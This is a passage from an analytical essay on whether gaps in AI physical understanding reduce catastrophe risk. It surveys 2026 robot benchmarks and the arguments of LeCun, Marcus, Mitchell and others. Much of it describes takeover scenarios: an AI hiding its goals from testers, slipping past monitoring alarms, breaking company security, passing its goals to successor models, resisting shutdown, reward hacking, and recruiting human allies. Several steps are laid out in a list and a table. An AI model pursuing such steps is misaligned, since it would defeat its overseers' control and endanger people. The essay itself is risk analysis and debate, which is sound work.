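*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of 81.9% on the same set of tasks when Astra had studied demonstrations and was allowed up to ten times as many steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again.

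Language models are usually better at deciding what to do than at doing it. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found a best score of 80.3% for planning tasks and 47.8% for manipulating objects. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in another simulator. Three scored above 95% at following instructions, such as picking the right block, but all four scored 39–47% at general manipulation, compared with 63–66% for leading robot policies.

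*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) provides the one direct comparison with people. It used 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as finding a cube under containers that have swapped places. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of attempts and people in 90.5%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because people picked from a menu of ready-made skills while Astra steered the arm itself. The simulator also paused while Astra thought, for about 18 seconds per decision. When the robot had to press a button at the right moment to stop a moving cube, Astra succeeded in 54% of attempts and people in 78%.

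### The table, the cat and the teenager

LeCun has long used three comparisons to show what AI lacks. No household robot can clear a dinner table, no machine understands the physical world as well as a house cat, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

The dinner table is still a fair challenge. In the simulator that Huang, Wang and colleagues used, the four models scored between 5% and 20% at tidying a desk. Long household chores were among Astra's weakest tasks in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, and in a more realistic trial it could lose track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open. But a result on a single task can mislead. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls in the simulator, yet they stacked real bowls in at least 70% of trials when Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave them a two-armed robot in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*.

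A cat's advantage over a language model in physical tasks is speed. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulated robot that needed 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, for 30 seconds of movement. The calls took about two and three quarter hours in total, and the researchers had to keep pausing the simulation to wait for them, whereas a cat has to act in real time.

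LeCun's teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, is an example of learning from little experience. Astra can learn from demonstrations, but they help less as the task becomes less like what it was shown, whereas the teenager can soon drive on unfamiliar roads. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, using systems built specifically for driving and trained on far more than 20 hours of it. LeCun is right that this is an inefficient way to learn, but a catastrophe scenario that involves driving requires only a machine that can drive, however long it took to train.

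### How fast the gap is closing

Leet and colleagues give the best measurement of how fast models are improving, because they ran nine models on the same real robot. The six tasks included capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned credit for partial progress. The best models averaged 45–48%. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 54 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days.

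The score cannot keep doubling every 54 days for long, because at that rate the record of 48.4% would reach 100% in about eight weeks. The remaining failures may also be harder to fix. When a strong model scored badly, it had usually made a mistake it could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid until it shot out of reach. After such a mistake, more attempts would help only if someone put the object back.

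Progress is also concentrated in a few models. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a test of three-dimensional reasoning through action, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.1 and GPT-6 Astra 65.0, but the median of ten leading models was 23.1. Results on real robots vary widely with the set-up. Leet and colleagues cite a study in which Astra could write its own control programs and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, though a task could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts and never finished a sorting task.

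The other route is a separate system that an agent can call as a tool. One candidate is Meta's V-JEPA 2, a video model built on a design LeCun proposed, which leaves out unpredictable detail. Li and colleagues added a small classifier to a version of it and gave it the video test described above. It was right 73.2% of the time, one percentage point behind people, but it disagreed with the majority of people on 26.4% of the scenes. When the people were split into two groups, the groups' majorities disagreed on only 4.8%. V-JEPA 2 did better than people with linked objects and worse with dominoes and rolling objects. Li and colleagues suspect that it relies more on statistical regularities than on simulating what happens next.

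A tool can be useful even if its mistakes differ from people's, but predicting whether two objects will touch is much simpler than planning a repair. Robot policies are closer to practical use. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a robot policy proposed movements, and Astra reviewed and corrected them before the robot carried them out. Together, the two systems did substantially better than either did alone, but they needed considerable computing power. The division of labour makes sense because robot policies tend to be good at precise handling but poor at working out what somebody wants.

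Language models are also catching up with some specially trained systems. Given touch sensors and expert demonstrations to study, Astra succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at five tasks, including lifting a can and inserting a tube, according to *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision–Tactile–Language–Action Models* (2026). The best specially trained system succeeded in 96.2%.

### What this does to q

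For digital competence, q is close to zero if a scenario needs only rough skill, because the best agents already have it. A skeptic could still argue that these agents will never be reliable enough for a scenario in which one mistake reveals what the AI is doing.

For physical competence, q depends on the period and on how much reliability the scenario requires. Over the next year, q is probably high for scenarios like the unattended factory. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and today's models do much worse than 99%. A high q is hard to defend over ten years, because it would require the improvement of 2026 to stall well short of useful work and every other kind of robot system to stall as well.

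Suppose there is a 40% chance that language models still lack the necessary physical competence in ten years, and a 40% chance that no separate system can supply it. These are guesses, chosen to be fairly generous to the skeptic. The competence stays missing only if both routes fail. If the two failures were independent, the chance of this, q, would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They probably aren't independent, because a shortage of data about touch or of durable robot hands would hold back both routes. Even so, q cannot exceed 0.4, the chance of each failure.

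The earlier example assumed a 10% risk, nine tenths of which depended on the missing competence. A q of 0.9 reduced that risk to 1.9%. If q is instead between 0.16 and 0.4, the remaining risk ranges from 8.6% at the lower value to 6.4% at the higher one.

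## Extinction or takeover by a superintelligent machine

An AI would need more competence to take over the world than to cause any other kind of catastrophe, so if a missing world model rules out any scenario, it should rule out this one. LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell have all dismissed the takeover scenario, but mostly for other reasons.

### The two best-known versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. None includes a date. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that for all anyone knows it could happen this year or take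 ten years, but that predicting it will happen eventually is much easier.

Most of the book's second part is a story about Sable, an AI owned by a fictional company called Galvanic. AI in Context, which filmed the story, quotes the key passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on some mathematics problems. A person would need about fourteen thousand years to do that much thinking, even if each list of numbers counted as only one word.

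Galvanic's half a dozen tricks for stopping an AI from escaping all worked on earlier models, but they fail on Sable because its thoughts drift into a language that doesn't set off the alarm. Sable solves a few of the problems but leaves the most famous one alone, because solving it would attract attention. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and replace the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of a smaller successor model with weights that Sable prefers. Sable also builds an AI that specializes in biomedicine, and later in the story there is a global pandemic.

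The other version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming by March 2027 and AI research by August, and has a superintelligence by December. OpenBrain's training has rewarded success at tasks more reliably than honesty. One of its models, Agent-4, ends up with the goals of continuing to do research and gaining influence, and plans to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

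OpenBrain's staff find evidence of this and must decide whether to stop. In one ending they carry on, because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The American government uses the AI in the military and rapidly builds robots. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company slows down and gets its AI under control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

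Combined, the two versions have roughly these steps:

1. A company builds an AI that is better than people at AI research and uses it to build still better ones.
2. The AI acquires goals that its makers did not intend, and hides them.
3. It gets past the company's security and passes its goals on to its successors.
4. It gains influence outside the company by hacking, persuasion or official permission.
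5. It designs a weapon, such as a virus, that people cannot stop.
6. It acquires enough robots and factories to do without people.
7. It kills or disables everyone who could resist and keeps its machines running afterwards.

### The Munk debate

LeCun and Mitchell argued against this kind of scenario on June 22, 2023, in one of Canada's Munk Debates, where they opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for the motion. Two people who watched have published summaries. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, supported the motion and calls his own account heavily biased. Gans, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, opposed it but wrote that none of the four speakers had convinced him.

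In both accounts, LeCun argued mainly that people would keep AI under control, with engineers adding safeguards as they had to earlier dangerous technologies. According to von Wendt, he accepted that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing, and expected people to make it docile. He denied that a catastrophe was likely on the grounds of containment and motive, and relied little on the missing elements.

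According to Gans, Mitchell thought superintelligence was a long way off, because intelligence depends in some important way on having a living body and belonging to a society. She also thought that if it did come, its own intelligence would stop it from destroying the planet. The claim about bodies and society is the nearest either speaker came to the world-model argument, and it supports only the conclusion that superintelligence is far off. Her second claim is about motive, like the case she made to El País the following year. Her opponents usually reply that an AI could understand what we want without wanting it too.

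Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organizers held the second vote by email. They first reported a result of 61% to 39%, then corrected it to 64% to 36%. The skeptics won under the rules because they had gained votes. But the shift was only about three points, and almost two thirds of those who answered the email still saw an existential threat. How many people answered is not publicly known.

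LeCun also compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in a hundred million. Such a small number is very hard to justify with an argument about how engineers will behave. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, if there is even a one in a thousand chance that LeCun is wrong about engineers, and a 1% risk of extinction if he is, the risk would be a thousand times the asteroid figure.

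### "Complete B.S."

LeCun came closest to inferring safety from a missing world model in 2024, when the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S.," he answered, according to TechSpot. He said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and are not as smart as a house cat.

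Three of those four gaps have since narrowed a great deal, as the models' results in mathematics, freelance work and unfamiliar games show. LeCun still has good evidence only for the gap in physical understanding, although the best models improved quickly there in the second half of 2026.

The bigger problem is that he was asked about AI but gave reasons that were about language models. In the same interview he allowed that machines might one day match people in every area, though not through language models. So his four gaps support the claim that today's kind of AI will not threaten humanity, but not his broader claim that the threat is nonsense.

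By October 2026 LeCun was giving different reasons. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When she asked about recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, he blamed the people who had designed the environments and called the incidents "totally preventable". He also said that executives who warn that AI could kill everyone are doing great harm, and that many people who work on AI safety have an agenda. Someone could believe all of this and still think that language models understand the world perfectly well. The claim that good design prevents such incidents is about containment, and it is reassuring only if companies design well. LeCun says many don't, and he thinks a lot of AI laboratories have no real grasp of cybersecurity.

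### Marcus from 2025 to 2026

Marcus has written about extinction more often than the others, and his opinion has moved. In a 2025 essay, Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the forecast "a house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it needs eight things to happen, that each has a one in twenty chance (which he thought absurdly generous), and that they are independent. The chance of all eight is then

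0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^−11,

or about one in 26 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-twenty chance assigned to each step. If each step has an even chance, the result is 0.4%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI that had automated its own research would be more likely to manage the rest. Marcus was also calculating the probability of one detailed story. He is right that people overrate the likelihood of vivid stories, but a takeover could happen in many other ways, and the chance of a takeover is the sum over all of them.

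His better objection is that the forecasters never properly explain how OpenBrain makes each AI in the story more impressive than the last. At one point the improvement comes from data that the AI generates for itself. Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to generate reliable data on what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, because nobody can check it. This is in effect an argument about world models, and it applies to the social world as much as the physical one.

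Marcus concluded that parts of the story might never happen and that it would take far longer to unfold, "by years if not decades". He highly doubted that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) would arrive within three years, but could not promise that it would take more than ten. So far the delay has been shorter than he suggested. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their story, and in July they raised that to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, though they did conclude that progress was slower than they had predicted. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

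In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of extinction from almost nothing to "maybe 3%". He explains in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that he was reacting to Grok 4, not to machines getting smarter. Elon Musk's company had just released the model, which praised Hitler, and the company seemed unable to control it. Marcus imagined someone with Musk's wealth and political reach putting such an AI, "not necessarily very smart", in charge of a worldwide fleet of robots. He also doubted that any AI could be reliably good unless it could represent moral principles and reason about them. So in the one route to extinction that Marcus took seriously, a lack of understanding adds to the danger.

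Even then he thought humanity would probably survive, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He also put the chance of Musk getting his billions of robots this decade near zero.

His latest statement followed a media storm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed in public, and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, for four reasons:

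- Motive: he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be any time soon.
- Timing: machines are not superintelligent yet, though he writes that this is "presumably true eventually".
- Resilience: people who predict doom keep underrating humanity, and know nothing about how wars work.
- The missing link: even a superintelligence that wanted us dead would have to find a way to kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would.

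Of Marcus's arguments, only the one about timing could rest on a missing world model, and it concerns when superintelligence might arrive. His best argument is that the link from superintelligence to extinction is missing. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND also found it very hard to work out how an AI could kill everybody, and Marcus is right that the extinction chapters are the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the missing link only counts against extinction, and is compatible with an AI taking control and killing a tenth of humanity. His argument from human resilience is also limited, because genetic diversity and remote islands protect well against a single virus but much less well against an opponent that stays in control for decades and can keep trying.

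Marcus acknowledges this. When the book came out, he responded, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In October 2026, he predicted that AI would cause deaths and said that companies could not be left to regulate themselves, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

### Dismissals that don't mention understanding

Some skeptics reach a similar conclusion without claiming that AI is missing anything. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one. He is happy for people to discuss it but thinks it is very harmful as the dominant way of talking about AI. He blames the summer's incidents on bad engineering. He blames the talk of extinction on naive young employees and on companies that want attention and an excuse for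 missing their targets.

Jordan denies that this catastrophe is likely or should be a priority, and most of his case is about why people believe in the risk. They could believe in it for bad reasons and still be right. He also directly attacks one argument, which he attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, that we have worked out how the brain learns, can copy it in silicon as often as we like, and can pool what the copies learn until they become superintelligent. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. The Sable and Agent-4 stories don't depend on anyone having understood the brain, but both rely on huge numbers of copies that share what they learn, so part of his objection applies to them.

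The most careful dismissal of this kind is a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility" but extremely unlikely, and argue that it should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They grant superintelligence for the sake of argument, and say that even the models of 2023 arguably had some understanding of the world, so their case doesn't depend on AI being stupid.

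Their argument starts with how one species drives another extinct, by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does not compete with us for resources, because we supply them. People mine the metals, run the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables. A superintelligence would realize that it needs us, much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen, and would want to keep us alive. It could do without us only if the whole chain from mine to data centre were automated, and people would have many chances to stop before then. The essay is a main source of the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument that Swoboda and colleagues examined.

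This is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against takeover, since an AI that needs human workers has a reason to control them as well as to keep them alive. The argument also relied on a forecast that robotics would keep lagging far behind the rest of AI, and developments in 2026 have made that forecast less certain. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might persuade people to build its power stations or use weapons for it. They propose training the public to resist manipulation, as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That may work against today's models but may not work against the superintelligence they had granted in their argument.

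### Which steps need which competence

The table applies the dependence test to the seven steps.

| Step | What the AI must predict | Could others supply it? | Could it try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI research | Which programs and experiments will work | Partly, by human researchers | Yes |
| Hide its goals | What testers will look for | No | Seldom, once they suspect it |
| Get past security | How software and guards will respond | Partly, with stolen tools or paid help | Sometimes |
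| Gain influence | What officials, customers and voters will accept | Yes, by allies and paid advisers | Usually |
| Make a weapon | How organisms and laboratory equipment behave | Partly, by laboratories that take orders | Yes, until someone notices |
| Acquire robots | How machines move, wear and break | Yes, while people want the robots | Yes |
| Run everything alone | Every kind of breakdown | No | Not after a serious one |

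The first four steps take place in software, institutions and human minds, where physical competence matters little. A skeptic has better grounds for doubting that an AI could be reliable enough to hide its goals for months from people looking for them.

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that the research step had never been observed, since in sixty years nobody had seen a machine keep improving itself and people had thought of every major advance in design. A year later, that record does little to settle whether a machine could do so. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. People still direct the research, so this is not yet the runaway process El Louadi had in mind, but it is what the beginning of one would look like.

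Physical competence matters from the weapon stage onwards, but even then the AI may not need it at once, because people can do the physical work. In *AI 2027*, the government builds the robots for its contest with China. All the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe exist in the story, but nobody uses them. People might not be able to build the robots as fast as in the story, though. Marcus doubts the assumption that car factories could easily switch to making them.

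Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the forecast's authors, distinguishes two things that might hold AI back: a shortage of computing power for research, and the time it takes to build factories and get permission to use them. The forecasters don't dispute the second, but they think the first would not slow research much, because cleverer researchers can get more out of the same chips. In this account, an AI becomes superintelligent inside data centres before it learns to run factories.

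The last step depends entirely on physical competence, for the same reasons that running an unattended factory does, so a 2026 language model that somehow killed everyone would soon shut itself down by accident.

But both stories are about superintelligence rather than the language models of 2026. By assumption, Sable and Agent-4's successors have the missing competence, because a superintelligence beats the best humans at almost every mental task, including planning a repair. Current models' inability to predict a seesaw is relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning because it suggests there is some time before such a machine could exist, but it doesn't rule out one being built later.

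If a takeover of this kind requires a superintelligence, the point can be written as

P(takeover by year T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(takeover by T | superintelligence by T).

If language models lack a world model, a superintelligent machine is less likely to be built by any given date. That does not change the probability that such a machine, once built, would cause extinction or take over, which depends on its motives and on whether people could contain it. To rule out the scenario on this basis, a critic would have to show that the probability of building such a machine is zero for every date, and LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell do not try to. LeCun has no doubt that machines will match humans, Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come, and Mitchell claimed in 2023 that it would not come soon.

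In the earlier formula, d is close to 1 here because almost all the risk depends on the missing competence, so the remaining risk is about R(1 − q).

A takeover that leaves people alive would be easier than extinction. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, described one in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. An AI working against a government could "recruit human allies" and "play off humans with conflicting goals", according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If the government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Human allies could do the physical work, so an AI with only digital and social competence could get quite far this way. The weakness of this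 approach would be that allies, unlike the robots in these scenarios, can change their minds.

### LeCun's own research programme

In 2024, LeCun argued that AI was too limited to be a threat because it lacked planning and physical understanding. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build machines that have both. If it succeeds, his argument will no longer apply to those machines.

They would also be closer to the machines in the takeover stories than a chatbot is. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that understanding the world is different from steering it. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering takes feedback, memory, some means of acting, and lasting goals. This is a fair reason to be relaxed about a system that only answers questions. But agents already have feedback and means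 of acting, and LeCun's design adds a goal and a way of searching for plans that achieve it.

LeCun would answer that such a machine is safer, because one that can foresee harm can be built to reject any plan that causes it. He may be right, but prediction helps a machine pursue a goal its makers got wrong just as much as it helps it avoid accidents. Which effect matters more depends on whether people can give the machine the right goals and limits, so LeCun's case depends on people being able to control it, as it did in the Munk debate.

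The danger also doesn't depend on LeCun's company. For its film, AI in Context removed Sable's numerical reasoning and its ability to think as one mind across many chips, making it more like a scaled-up version of current language models. The group wanted to show that a risky scenario may not require a major design breakthrough. LeCun would reject that, and this is his main disagreement with people who fear a takeover soon.

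### How soon

If the missing world model mainly affects when superintelligence arrives, forecasts matter a good deal, and in November 2026 several forecasts shifted to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the team member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance that the automated researcher would arrive before 2029.

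Their largest single piece of evidence was METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. They take it to mean that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts reality five months ahead of their 2025 story on that measure. Under their own model, the chance of so large an effect by now was less than 4%, which is a reason to take the news seriously but also not to trust the model much. METR itself would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The team's other methods mostly gave dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

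Lifland and colleagues forecast an AI that could automate all white-collar work. Such an AI could run a company's accounts and its laboratory's computers, but it wouldn't need to do physical work, such as repairing the laboratory's plumbing, to fit the forecast. If they are right, the early steps of a takeover could be possible by 2028, while the late ones would still depend on robots or on people willing to help.

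Christiano is just as worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Toronto lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge as humans are today, and a person could no more stop them than stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it, so Marcus's point that it is hard to kill everyone doesn't rebut his warning.

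A few days later he gave Patel (2026) estimates in *Paul Christiano*. On the current course, he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and a takeover risk in that year that is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Taken at face value, and if a takeover needs a superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives. Someone who accepted that 30% but saw only a 1% chance of superintelligence within a year would put the takeover risk at 0.3%. Two readers can therefore differ in how worried they are almost entirely because they expect superintelligence at different times.

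Christiano also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could develop abilities that leave humans little chance of competing with it, and that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. This is plausible if one already accepts that there will be a superintelligence. The robot experiments of 2026 offer some support, because GPT-6 Astra did better after studying demonstrations, but the demonstrations helped less as the tasks grew less familiar. Christiano is an unusual critic of the industry because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants laboratories to stop working on better algorithms "right now".

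METR is calmer about current models. In October 2026 it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". LeCun also argued in 2024 that AI was not capable enough to be dangerous in this way, but METR applied that reasoning to particular models on a particular date. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about 2027, models will soon be too capable for it to hold.

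## Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Sable and Agent-4 are dangerous because they end up with goals their makers never intended. Many skeptics will accept for the sake of argument that a machine could be that capable, but they reject this part of the story. They doubt that a machine clever enough to take over the world would badly misread a simple order or want to rule.

### The paperclip machine

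In the best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, somebody programs a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. In Heylighen's (2026) retelling in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the AI finds ways to turn any material into paperclips, including sand, air and people, and doesn't stop until it has used up the universe. People are too slow to grasp its strategy and cannot reason with it. The AI harms them without any ill will, because its goal leaves out everything its owners care about except paperclips.

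Heylighen compares the owners to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat or hug his family. In a similar story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI told to maximize human happiness measures it by counting smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny smileys. In all three stories, somebody replaces what they want with something easier to count. Social scientists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Schools that teach to the test are an example.

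A machine can also acquire a bad goal that nobody wrote down. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a model can earn the score by fooling the program that awards it, training will strengthen that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model trained to write working code can learn something closer to "pass the tests". Agent-4 acquires its goals in roughly this way.

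### Two claims about intelligence and goals

Bostrom's example relies on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, however trivial. The idea comes from decision theory, in which an ideal agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and U(o) is how much the agent values it. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, and U is its goal. You can replace U with "number of paperclips" and leave P as it was. If real machines work at all like this, a better world model makes a machine better at getting what it wants without changing what it wants.

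The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that some things help with almost any goal, including money, computing power, staying switched on and getting rid of obstacles. A paperclip machine therefore has a reason to seek power even though its only goal is to make paperclips.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine can bring about two outcomes with the computers it has, and eight others if it first takes over more computers. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, taking over more computers will be its best option in 80% of cases. The weak point is the assumption that the goal is random. Developers try to choose goals, and a machine with the goal of doing what its users ask and leaving everything else alone would have little reason to take over other computers.

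Neither claim makes a catastrophe likely by itself. The orthogonality thesis is only about which machines are possible, and people might never build a clever one with a terrible goal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares co-wrote, goes much further. It argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with anything like today's methods is human extinction.

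Some people who worry about AI reject that step. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter, so its values would not have to match ours exactly.

Instrumental convergence has critics too. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects that people have defined it too vaguely for it to predict much, and that the most charitable reading describes real AI systems badly. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert, wants a theory with more evidence behind it. This is a fair point, because although the toy calculation is valid, how far it applies to a given machine depends on that machine's goals, which only evidence can reveal.

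### Mitchell's argument from common sense

Melanie Mitchell made her best-known objection on the Munk Debates podcast, in a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that took place before the stage debate of 2023. A forum post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, summarizes it. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A truly intelligent machine understands what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions.
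2. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would not have understood what we meant.
3. So that machine would lack common sense that even humans have, and it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent.

Mitchell's conclusion is about what to call the machine. According to the post, she and Russell were using "intelligence" in different senses. For Russell, an intelligent system can influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals. For Mitchell, intelligence also includes something like being friendly or helpful. Under her definition, the paperclip machine is not intelligent, but it still turns everybody into paperclips. To show that we are safe from it, she would need to add that a machine without her kind of intelligence could not do so much damage.

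The second premise is also doubtful, because the machine might understand us perfectly and not care. Russell replied that a powerful AI could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and that "good" is very hard to write down as a single objective. A commenter on the post accepts that a capable AI could probably tell what we say from what we mean, but sees no guarantee that it would then correct its own goals. Similarly, people sometimes discover that their parents wanted them to want something different, and don't change their goals as a result.

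The most important reply to Mitchell is that she gives a good reason to expect a very intelligent machine to know what people meant, but no reason to expect it to care. A good tax lawyer knows what the legislature was trying to achieve with a rule and uses that knowledge to find the loophole. A con artist has plenty of common sense about what victims believe and would object to. In the formula above, knowing what people meant improves P, but caring about it would have to be part of U.

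She could answer that a model that learns to recognize our intentions may also learn to act on them, because developers reward language models for giving people what they meant to ask for. That is a reasonable hope, and researchers can test it by watching what agents do when a task has a loophole.

### LeCun on domination and guardrails

In an interview with The Hub before the Munk debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that machines will lack that wish because we will build them to be subservient. He said that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate because we are a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He also said that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to be leaders.

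LeCun is probably right that intelligence and ambition are separate. His argument is close to the orthogonality thesis, since he assumes that a machine can have any level of intelligence without having human goals. But the paperclip machine takes control of the world's metal without any ambition, because it needs metal to make paperclips. To answer that worry, LeCun has to show that people will succeed in giving machines safe goals, which is the second half of his case.

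He told The Hub that safety is "just another engineering problem" and that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Engineers had to invent the jet engine before they could make it reliable, which they later did. If people could not make AI safe, he said, they would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He also thought he had a possible solution, but admitted that nobody had built it, so nobody knew whether it worked.

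The guardrails in LeCun's design are extra tests that a plan must pass before the machine carries it out. They face the Midas problem, because somebody has to define harm for the machine. Heylighen, who is no alarmist, points out that people disagree about whether drugs, junk food or abortion are harmful. A guardrail also can reject a plan only if the machine foresees the harm, so a machine with a poor world model would let through dangerous plans that it predicted would turn out well.

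Engineers made jet engines safe by testing them, studying the ones that failed and improving the design. That method works for AI as long as the failures are small or the people in charge can switch the machine off, conditions the turbojet comparison also leaves out. LeCun expects both to hold, since he thinks developers will start with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in closed environments and make them smarter gradually.

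LeCun told The Hub that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would stay so even if making them larger brought them to human-level intelligence, which he doubted. He bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. Three and a half years later, language models are still the leading kind of AI. His reassurance about goals and guardrails therefore applies to machines still under development, not to the ones companies have deployed.

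### The frame problem

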